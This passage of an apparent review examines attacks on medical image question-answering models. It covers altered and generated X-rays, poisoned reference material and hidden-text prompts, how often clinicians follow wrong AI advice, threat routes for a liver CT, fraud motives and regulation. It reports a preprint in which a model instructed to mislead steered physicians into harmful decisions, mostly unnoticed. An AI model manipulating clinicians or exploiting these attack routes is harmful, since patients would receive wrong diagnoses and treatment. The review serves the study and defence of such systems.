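| Manipulated images per 100,000 | Clean images passed | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
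| 10 | 99% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 950 | 990 | 49% |

A detector's AUC isn't enough to place it in this table, because AUC doesn't depend on how common attacks are. Tests with few images also can't establish a very low false alarm rate. Ma and colleagues had at most 1,677 clean chest X-rays for testing. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on these, its true false alarm rate could be up to about 0.18% at 95% confidence, or roughly 180 per 100,000 clean images.

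Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their errors were independent. With two detectors as good as the one in the example, about 10 false alarms and 9 true ones would remain. But detectors that use the same internal values would probably make many of the same mistakes, for instance on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

Alarms about wrong answers are correct far more often than alarms about manipulated inputs, because wrong answers are common. Wienholt and colleagues found that GPT-4o had wrongly answered 70% of the questions that the strict filter rejected, and GPT-4.1 had wrongly answered 78% of those rejected for it. Such an alarm is a reason to look at the image again, but it is weak evidence of an attack.

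## Studies of whether clinicians notice

If software doesn't detect an attack, the clinician who reads the answer is the last check. Noticing a false image and noticing a wrong answer are different skills. An attacker might shift the pixels of an X-ray by a few brightness steps so that the model reports no pneumothorax. The air around the lung would still be visible, so a doctor who looks at the X-ray could reject the answer without suspecting an attack. But if the attacker swaps in a fabricated X-ray of healthy lungs, the answer matches the image, and the doctor would have to suspect the image itself to catch the attack.

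### Recognising a generated X-ray

Tordjman and colleagues (2026), in *Radiology*, tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them fake. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated 77 of the fakes, which showed various parts of the body. RoentGen, an open model from Stanford, generated the other 55, all chest X-rays.

At first the radiologists didn't know the study's purpose. They rated the quality of the GPT-4o fakes and an equal number of real X-rays, and gave diagnoses. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said that some of the images came from AI. AI or Not, a company that makes detection software, wrongly presents the 41% as the share of fake X-rays that radiologists identified. The study doesn't establish what share of fakes an unwarned radiologist would catch. With so few readers, the 95% confidence interval for the 41% runs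 from about 22% to 64%, and by asking, the researchers gave the radiologists a hint they wouldn't get at work.

Once the radiologists knew that some X-rays were fake, they distinguished real from fake with an average accuracy of 75% on the GPT-4o set and 70% on the RoentGen set, compared with 50% for guessing. According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, individual scores on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists.

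Four chatbots also sorted the GPT-4o set into real and fake. GPT-4o scored 85%, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% (57% in the press release). The two OpenAI models may have had an advantage because an OpenAI model made the fakes.

In a hospital where fakes are rare, most of the X-rays that radiologists flagged as fake would be real, as with software detectors. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake and radiologists correctly identified 75% of both real and fake images, only 0.3% of the images they flagged would be fake.

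Tordjman describes the fakes as too perfect, with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and fractures that often crossed only one side of the bone. The researchers caution that updates to GPT-4o and similar models may change these telltale signs (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

Such flaws arise because the model generates the whole image. An adversarial perturbation leaves the real bones in place and adds a faint pattern, so the 75% figure doesn't measure whether radiologists can see one. The interns' ratings of MedFocusLeak's altered images come closer to testing that, but the interns judged image quality against the originals.

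Editing part of a real scan falls between these extremes, and two older studies tested it. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky et al., 2019) used software to insert lung tumours into CT scans and to remove real ones. Three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering accepted nearly all the altered scans as genuine. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images* (Zhou et al., 2021) altered mammograms to mislead a cancer detection model, and five radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Image-editing software has improved much since then, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

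### Following wrong advice on a real image

When the image is genuine and the answer is wrong, the main danger is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when their own evidence contradicts it. Researchers have studied it most closely in mammography, usually with software that marks suspicious areas or suggests a rating rather than software that answers questions.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, published in *European Radiology* in 2026. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first without AI, then with AI advice, and then with both the advice and heatmaps, which highlight the areas that most influenced the software. The advice was a rating similar to BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for mammograms. In 30% of cases, the researchers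 secretly moved the rating by one category.

When the radiologists saw the altered advice before forming an opinion, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it afterwards, they gave up a correct opinion for the wrong advice in 33.9%. The two rates measure slightly different behaviour, but they suggest that deciding first gives little protection. Some of the 36.1% may not reflect bias, because radiologists can differ by one category without advice. Pesapane and colleagues warn against treating their results as real-world rates, because half the mammograms showed cancer and the advice was wrong far more often than it would be from a working product.

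*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on mistakes that commercial software had actually made, not planted errors. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the software and again six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median share of these cancers that readers caught fell from 71% (ten cancers) without the software to 39% (between five and six) with it.

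Another 14 mammograms showed no cancer, but the software had marked something suspicious. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these alone and 39% with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one mammogram on which six of the ten readers reported a false finding when reading alone, but only two did with the software. The software had marked three areas on it but scored none above 35 out of 100, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

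Taib and colleagues interpret the results as automation bias, but readers who became less willing to recall women in the second round would also have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. Eye tracking provides some support for automation bias. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on fewer points per second when they had the software (0.44 instead of 0.47). Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that search behaviour changed only where the software was wrong. But the difference in gaze is only about 6%, which seems small compared with a fall of 32 percentage points in sensitivity.

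If the bias is real, it favours an attacker who wants to hide a disease, because that attacker needs the model to report nothing and the readers in this study did worst when the software reported nothing.

### Does experience protect?

In the best-known experiment on this question, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong ratings reduced very experienced readers' accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5% and inexperienced readers' accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8%.

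In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, with either a sensible or a misleading estimate of cancer risk. Residents in their fourth or fifth year chose the right next step in 90.7% of cases with sensible estimates and 89.3% with misleading ones. For less advanced residents, the figure fell from 77.3% to 45.3%.

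| Experiment | Measure when the advice was wrong | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, mammograms | Correct ratings | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Pesapane, mammograms, advice shown first | Wrong advice followed | 41.7% | 30.0% |
| Dusunceli Atman, written cases | Correct next step | 45.3% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in all three experiments, but by very different amounts, perhaps because some errors were more obvious than others. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' misleading estimates differed from the sensible ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the advanced residents evidently noticed. Their median confidence in the estimate fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, while the junior residents' fell only from 4 to 3. Pesapane and colleagues moved their advice by only one category, and even the experienced radiologists often followed it. Experience may therefore protect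 least against plausible errors, which are the ones an attacker would aim for. The residents in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study read descriptions of the findings, so it didn't test whether they could see them on an image.

### Explanations can help or persuade

An explanation might let a clinician see where the model went wrong. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed 36.1% of altered ratings without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. However, the session with heatmaps came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice, so practice or recall may explain some of the improvement.

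Other studies give less reason for confidence in explanations. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an older experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians given deliberately biased advice were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes another study, in which explanations that pointed to parts of a chest X-ray made doctors trust the software's diagnosis faster, whether or not it was right.

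*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists received either no advice or advice from GPT-4 in the form of a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The study is closer to medical VQA than the mammography experiments are, because GPT-4 produced its advice from the images as well as the text.

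Seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no advice. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice don't support this. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model 30.4% of the time when they saw its reasoning. When they saw a single diagnosis with a brief text, they did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the text was correct. When the researchers kept only cases in which the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, reasoning had no significant advantage.

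The ranked list had the worst result, with radiologists agreeing with its top diagnosis 63.3% to 80.0% of the time when that diagnosis was wrong. GPT-4 made only four to seven errors per format, and not always on the same cases, so the gap between formats may partly reflect differences in case difficulty.

Song and colleagues studied how ten readers used a model's advice on 100 chest cases. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that when the advice was well argued, readers rejected fewer correct suggestions but accepted more wrong ones. In one case, the model named the wrong kind of chest tumour but argued for it persuasively, and four of five readers accepted it. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

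Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer written questions. The physicians then saw a model's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The figures below cover the cases in which the physician was right at first and the model was wrong.

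| Physician's view of the sources | Kept the right answer | Switched to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the model's answer | 23 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive sources at random. A physician who was already wavering may have been quicker to see support in a source, so the table doesn't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. But attacks such as MedThreatRAG plant false reports in the material a system searches, and the table suggests that such a report could not only mislead the model but also persuade the doctor when the model cites it.

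### A model told to mislead

In all these experiments, the software gave wrong advice without using persuasion. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (October 2026), tested a model instructed to persuade. In the study, 225 physicians from 42 countries made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Each physician unknowingly used two versions of the same model. The researchers had instructed one to steer physicians towards options that experts had agreed were correct, and the other towards options they had agreed were harmful.

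| | Helpful version | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians.

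Some physicians seem to have resisted being misled much better than others. The study covered 2,485 decisions, or about 11 per physician. If each physician made half of these with the misleading version, and each of those decisions had an independent 49% chance of being harmful, only about six of the 225 physicians would have made no harmful decisions, but 35 made none. Experience doesn't seem to explain this, so it would be useful to know what those 35 did differently.

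The 47-point gap in harmful decisions compares a misleading assistant with a helpful one, so it doesn't measure how much worse the physicians did than they would have without an assistant. The cases were also simulated, as Yesil Science's *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (2026) points out, and physicians may be more careful when a real patient is at risk.

This experiment did not involve manipulated images. The misleading version had instructions to pursue a harmful goal throughout a conversation. A model that misreads an altered X-ray has no such instructions, and may give one wrong answer and then contradict itself when the doctor asks a follow-up question. The results are therefore most relevant to attacks that rewrite a system's standing instructions or use hidden text to make the model keep supporting a false diagnosis.

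### Is a human in the loop enough?

Hospitals and developers can argue that a wrong answer does no harm as long as a clinician makes the final decision. This safeguard works only if the clinician examines the image, forms an independent view, notices that it conflicts with the model's answer and trusts their own judgment.

Clinicians often decline to follow flawed AI advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians imperfect AI advice about patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Those who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the advice. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, radiologists declined to follow the altered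 rating in nearly two thirds of cases even without heatmaps.

Working with AI can also make clinicians better overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, in which a classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who received a chatbot's report from notes by doctors who didn't. The doctors therefore don't seem to have copied the chatbot's text, but the result doesn't show whether they would have caught a dangerous error in it.

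In these experiments, clinicians were a useful but insufficient check. If three quarters of attacks on a model succeeded, and clinicians followed its wrong answers as often as Pesapane's radiologists followed altered ratings, 27% of attacked cases would end in a wrong decision without heatmaps and 13% with them. The true figures could be quite different, but the remaining risk would be negligible only if clinicians rejected almost every wrong answer, and they did not come close to that in any of these experiments.

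How well a clinician can check an answer also depends on the type of attack. A perturbation too faint to see doesn't affect the clinician's reading of the image, so that reading can serve as an independent check. A fabricated image deceives both the clinician and the model, and a false reference document can do the same. If the clinician never opens the image, perhaps because the software is supposed to save time, there is no independent check.

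Telling clinicians to trust AI less would prevent some of these errors but cause others. In an endoscopy study, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct advice and gave a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one despite correct advice from the software.

Hospitals could instead measure how well the check works. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, which would show how often the software leads clinicians to change a right decision to a wrong one. In an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, Paola Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its software on cases that represent its own patients. These tests could reveal a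 faulty update, but they would probably miss an attack on a single patient.

None of these studies showed clinicians a medical VQA system's answers to manipulated images or questions. Spitzer and colleagues used a vision-language model but did not manipulate its inputs, while Barrit and colleagues made a model mislead physicians without altering an image. In a direct test, researchers would give clinicians the image, the question and the model's answer, and would add a perturbation or hidden text to some of the images. They would compare how clinicians perform on attacked cases, on cases where the model makes ordinary errors, and without the model. Before revealing the study's purpose, they would ask clinicians whether anything had seemed wrong.

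Clinicians might catch errors caused by attacks more or less often than ordinary errors. Models tend to make ordinary errors on difficult images, which clinicians may also misread, whereas an attack can cause a wrong answer about an easy image. Any doctor who looked at the chest X-ray that LLaVA-Med described as an abdomen would notice the mistake. It would be much harder to catch a model that confidently and wrongly answered "no pneumothorax" when the air appeared only as a thin line on the X-ray.

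## Evidence from real use: routes to patients, reported incidents and rules

An attack on a medical VQA system can harm patients only if someone uses the system's answers to make decisions. Regulators have authorised more than a thousand AI products for medicine, but most perform narrower tasks than answering questions about images.

### What is in use in late 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI-enabled medical devices included 1,430 authorisations up to December 2025, 1,094 of them in radiology, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a company's announcement of a peer-reviewed study. The FDA states that the list is incomplete, and it covers devices that companies may sell, whether or not hospitals use them. Approval and use can differ widely. South Korea had approved 549 AI devices by mid-2026, but its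 national health insurance covered only 49, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's medical AI advances, but clinical adoption remains slow* (2026).

Many of these products look for particular findings. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a recent one that detects and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. It uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

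Tools that draft radiology reports come closer to medical VQA, because they turn an image into written findings. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, describes two American examples, from Cognita and Aidoc. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces a third designation. Breakthrough designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and a faster review, but it doesn't authorise sales. In Europe, a2z Radiology AI announced a certified product in November 2026. In *딥노이드 "생성형 의료AI 상용화 시작"*, the Korean newspaper 헤럴드경제 covers the launch of M4CXR, which drafts a chest X-ray report in 2.3 seconds.

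| Product | What it produces | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Marks on suspected abnormalities | Cleared in the US, September 2026 |
| a2z-Drafter | List of findings on CT scans, for sorting cases and drafting reports | Certified in the EU, November 2026; not cleared in the US |
| M4CXR | Draft chest X-ray reports | Licensed in South Korea, July 2026 |
| Cognita's software | Draft chest X-ray reports | US breakthrough designation, March 2026 |
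| Aidoc's First Read | Draft text on four life-threatening findings | US breakthrough designation, June 2026 |
| Harrison.ai's software | Draft radiology reports | US breakthrough designation, November 2026 |

Palmer reports that American radiology practices already use unauthorised drafting tools in research studies that ethics boards have approved. Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group, planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units in summer 2026. An emergency doctor might then read the draft before a radiologist does.

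None of these announcements mentions a doctor typing a question, so misleading questions matter less for these products. Altered pixels or hidden text might still affect them, but the attack experiments in earlier sections didn't test any of the products.

General chatbots answer typed questions about an uploaded scan, which makes them the easiest form of medical VQA to access. Official device counts exclude them and don't show how many patients or doctors use them this way. Providers can block such use. In 2024, Clusmann and colleagues couldn't test Gemini 1.5 on radiology images because its safeguards blocked them.

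### One liver CT, from clinic to treatment

Suppose a patient with cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, has a CT scan at an outside clinic that shows a tumour three centimetres across. The clinic sends the scan to a hospital, where a doctor asks a vision-language model, "Is there a lesion in the liver?" The answer informs a decision about treatment. Clusmann and colleagues point out several points on this route where someone could change the input, and the table also lists the hospital's own archive.

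| Stage | Possible alteration | Who receives the altered input |
|---|---|---|
| Disc from the clinic | Someone edits or swaps files on an unprotected disc | Model and doctors |
| Transfer between servers | An intruder replaces the scan on its way | Model and doctors |
| Hospital archive | An insider or intruder changes the stored scan | Model and doctors |
| Doctor's browser | A malicious extension changes the image or question | Model only |
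| Outside model provider | An insider or intruder changes the input on arrival | Model only |

Discs have long been a security weakness. In Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), the neuroradiologist Reza Forghani warns hospitals never to load one without careful review, because it can carry malware. But a malware scanner would not flag a CT with altered pixels, since the file is still an ordinary image.

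If an attacker alters the scan in the browser or at the provider, the hospital's archive still holds the original. A radiologist who opens it will probably see the tumour and reject the model's answer that there is none. But the archive will contain no trace of the attack, so the hospital may well record the wrong answer as an ordinary error.

If an image is altered on the disc, in transfer or in the archive, doctors see the altered version too. Their reading is a useful check against a faint perturbation or tiny text, but not if the attacker has painted out the tumour. If three doctors each had a 30% chance of missing a tumour and their errors were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But their errors may not be independent when the image is forged, because a convincing forgery can deceive all three.

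The best evidence that a scan was forged may be the clinic's own report, which a radiologist wrote before the scan left the clinic. For example, a report of a three-centimetre tumour would contradict an image altered to show a healthy liver. This check works only if the report is sent separately, because someone who can edit a scan on a disc can also edit a report stored on the same disc.

Comparing a scan with the patient's earlier ones can expose only some forgeries. It could reveal a swapped scan, because the bones and blood vessels would differ, or the removal of a tumour that doctors already knew about. But if the removed tumour was new, last year's scan also shows a healthy liver, so the forgery matches it. A fake tumour also passes this check, since a real one could have grown in the meantime.

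A biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for examination, would show that a fake tumour isn't there. But doctors often diagnose liver cancer in patients with cirrhosis from the scan alone, so a patient with cirrhosis might start treatment for a fake tumour without a biopsy. Biopsies offer almost no protection against a hidden tumour, because doctors rarely take a sample from a liver that looks healthy.

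Some harm can occur before any of these checks. The a2z product gives each finding a priority, which a hospital can use to decide which scans radiologists read first. If an attack hid a brain bleed from such a product, the scan could drop down the queue. A radiologist might read it correctly hours later, after the delay had harmed the patient.

### The same scan on a patient's phone

The patient could also open the scan at home, take a screenshot and ask a chatbot whether it looks normal. A malicious browser extension works as well on a home computer as on a hospital one, and the patient depends on the same outside provider. If a relative or a website supplied the image, someone could also have changed it before it reached the patient.

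Most of the hospital's checks are missing, because the patient can't read a CT, has no second reader and probably won't compare the answer with earlier scans. The 2026 skin study showed that asking again may not help. The patient's best protection is the clinic's written report, followed by an appointment with a doctor.

False reassurance is more likely to go uncorrected than a false alarm, because the patient may cancel the appointment that would have exposed the mistake. A patient who gets a false alarm will probably contact a doctor, who can correct it.

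Few attackers have a reason to target this patient, though, and an ordinary error is much more likely. The screenshot could cause one. A scan that covers 30 centimetres in slices 5 millimetres apart has 60 slices, and a three-centimetre tumour appears on about six of them. A patient who uploads one slice at random has a 90% chance of choosing one without the tumour. The chatbot could then describe the picture correctly and still mislead the patient about the liver.

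### Who would gain from a wrong answer

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that money is a more plausible motive for attacks than a wish to injure patients. They start with American health insurance, where doctors and hospitals want to be paid as much as possible, insurers want to pay as little as possible, and software helps decide which claims to approve.

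People already shape their data to suit that software. Some bill for a more expensive service than they provided, which is fraud, but other cases are less clear. Finlayson and colleagues cite a medical society that advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the claim. It suggested billing instead for the separate conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. The codes on such a claim can all be accurate, even though the doctor chose them to avoid a rejection.

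They then imagine how this could spread to images. An insurer might pay for removing a mole only if a model classifies a photograph of it as melanoma. A dishonest clinic could submit photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer checked that the photographs came from the right patient, the clinic could adversarially perturb the real one instead. An insurer that used medical VQA to ask, "Does this scan show a tumour?" would give clinics the same incentive.

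An attacker may also want to help a patient. In another of their examples, a doctor is certain that a patient needs a strong painkiller, but an insurer's risk model would block it, so the doctor adds wording to the record that secures approval. If a regulator let software measure the result of a trial, a drug company could have a commercial reason to alter the scans taken after treatment.

Borderline cases would suit a fraudster best, because experts often disagree about questions such as whether an unusual mole is cancer, and a reviewer may be unable to show that the model's answer was wrong. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, repeats two further arguments from Finlayson and colleagues. The first is that medical images are highly standardised, so an attack doesn't have to survive changes in lighting or position. The second is that many medical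 models share a similar design, which helps an attack made for one model work on another.

One objection is that cheating is easier without adversarial attacks. A clinic can send the insurer another patient's scan, and someone who has broken into a hospital's archive can delete scans or rewrite reports. Finlayson accepts much of this objection in his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019). He thinks attacks on diagnosis to hurt people are possible but not particularly likely. He compares them with attacks on pacemakers, which researchers had demonstrated more than a decade earlier but few people seemed motivated to carry out.

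Finlayson defends the fraud scenario by arguing that doctors would hesitate to send a plainly fake scan, for legal and moral reasons, and that many would feel more comfortable rotating an image or picking the most favourable of several. This argument is plausible, but it mainly supports the mildest forms of manipulation. A doctor unwilling to send someone else's scan might also be unwilling to add a computed pattern, which Finlayson and colleagues call overt fraud. Finlayson also notes that in 2019 he could find no insurer or regulator using image models for approvals.

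The objection applies most strongly to sabotage by someone who already controls a hospital's systems. It is weaker for people who legitimately supply the image, such as a clinic making a claim, because they don't need to break in, and for attackers who reach many patients at once. Clusmann and colleagues list criminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors as possible attackers, and a popular browser extension could give one of them access to prompts from many hospitals.

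Finlayson suggests asking whether the person who supplies the data and the person who runs the model want different things. A radiologist asking about a patient's scan usually wants the same thing as the hospital that runs the model, but a clinic that sends a scan to an insurer's model may want something different from the insurer. Finlayson also ranks attacks far below other problems with medical AI, such as distribution shift.

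### Has it happened?

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. In 2026, Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), told Healthcare in Europe that there were no published data on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically. He also said that such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, a claim that is hard to verify without published data.

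None of the studies and news reports discussed so far describes a confirmed case of someone altering a medical VQA system's input to change a real patient's diagnosis. A case could still be on file in an incident database, such as the FDA's collection of reports about device problems, so a systematic search of such databases that found nothing would be stronger evidence that none has occurred.

Hospitals suffer many other cyberattacks. Healthcare in Europe gives these official figures:

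| Place and year | Reported incidents in health care |
|---|---|
| European Union, 2024 | At least 289 cybersecurity incidents |
| United States, 2025 | 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches |

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment, which can delay diagnosis and treatment. A data breach exposes private records. Neither changes a model's answers about a scan, but the figures are still relevant because they show that intruders often get into health care systems, which some of the attacks on the liver CT require.

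They also show why the two kinds of attack would leave such different records. Ransomware criminals have to announce themselves to get paid, but someone who alters an answer succeeds only if nobody notices. To recognise the attack, a hospital would need to suspect the answer, find the exact image and question the model received, and compare them with the originals. If a doctor used a chatbot in a personal browser, the hospital may have no record of what the model received.

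Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone recognises and publicly reports any given attack. The chance of no reports would then be 82% after ten attacks and 13% after 100. If the chance of a report were 50%, ten attacks would almost certainly have produced at least one. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against frequent attacks only if people are looking for them.

A simpler explanation for the lack of reported incidents is that few hospitals seem to use these systems for decisions yet, so there has also been little to attack. The lack of reports so far is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if use became routine.

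### What the rules require

Three sets of rules bear on these systems most directly. None of them specifies a robustness test for answering questions about images.

| Rule | Approved medical product | General chatbot used by a patient |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Usually covered, after a delay | Usually not covered |
| US device cybersecurity law | Covered if it can connect to the internet | Usually not covered |
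| ACR–SIIM practice parameter (2026) | Covered when a radiology practice uses it | Not covered |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders' attempts to change their outputs. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model err. Such inputs clearly include adversarial perturbations and seem to include prompt injection. But the article doesn't specify a perturbation budget, a set of attacks or a minimum robust accuracy, so two developers could test very differently and both claim to comply.

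Medical software generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it under EU device law. The a2z product went through such an assessment. However, the National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. The AI Act also largely exempts systems that are on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A product certified in 2026 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years, although EU device law already requires protection against unauthorised access.

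In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A company that wants authorisation must plan how it will find and fix security flaws, provide updates, list the product's software components, and have processes that give reasonable assurance of security. These duties could make it harder to break into the system that stores the liver CT, but they don't require the company to show how often its model answers correctly when someone has altered the scan. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices mentioned poisoned data and inputs that evade a model, but it didn't set a pass mark either.

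The American College of Radiology (ACR) issued its first practice parameter for imaging AI in 2026, jointly with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). Under it, each practice should form a group to oversee AI, test products on local data before relying on them, and monitor their performance afterwards. Practices may also track how often doctors override the software. The document recommends encrypting data, restricting access and keeping audit logs, which would help an investigator reconstruct an attack. It doesn't mention testing with manipulated images or questions, and it states that it isn't a legal standard of care. ACR and SIIM had already published separate cybersecurity guidelines for radiology in 2025.

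The practice parameter explicitly covers vision-language models that the FDA doesn't regulate, so it would apply if a radiologist used a general chatbot at work. It recommends extra oversight for these models. It also recommends that only people who can accurately judge an AI output should use it, which rules out a patient with a CT screenshot.

Whether device law applies to a chatbot depends mainly on its maker's intended purpose. In AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, an expert named Lotter says the FDA still treats any device that analyses images directly as a medical device. According to the ACR document, imaging foundation models with broad outputs "are not currently regulated by the FDA for use in patient care". The two statements are compatible if ACR means that the FDA has not yet authorised such a model. But a company that sells a general assistant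 without promoting it for diagnosis can usually stay outside device law, even if patients upload scans every day.

European law makes a similar distinction. Under the AI Act, a hospital that turns a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool may take on the developer's duties. The Act separately requires makers of the most powerful general models to do adversarial testing. This testing is meant to find large-scale risks to society, so a company could comply without checking whether changing a few pixels makes its model miss a tumour.

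Writing a specific test would be difficult. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that checking every possible finding in a draft report would be infeasible, even without an attacker. The company a2z says it evaluated each of its product's 182 findings separately. Testing each finding against five kinds of attack, once to hide it and once to fake it, would take 1,820 tests.

Finlayson and colleagues thought early rules could prepare hospitals before attacks become common, but could also commit everyone to defences against the wrong threats. They doubted that regulators should hold back useful software until it resisted every attack, and proposed smaller steps, such as recording a digital fingerprint of each image when a machine captures it.

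A hospital could start even smaller by adding altered copies of a few scans to the local tests that ACR already recommends. ACR's planned accreditation programme for imaging AI may be the next chance to make this a formal requirement in the United States. According to AuntMinnie's *SIIM: Quality management needed for successful use of imaging AI*, the programme is expected to be approved in spring 2027.
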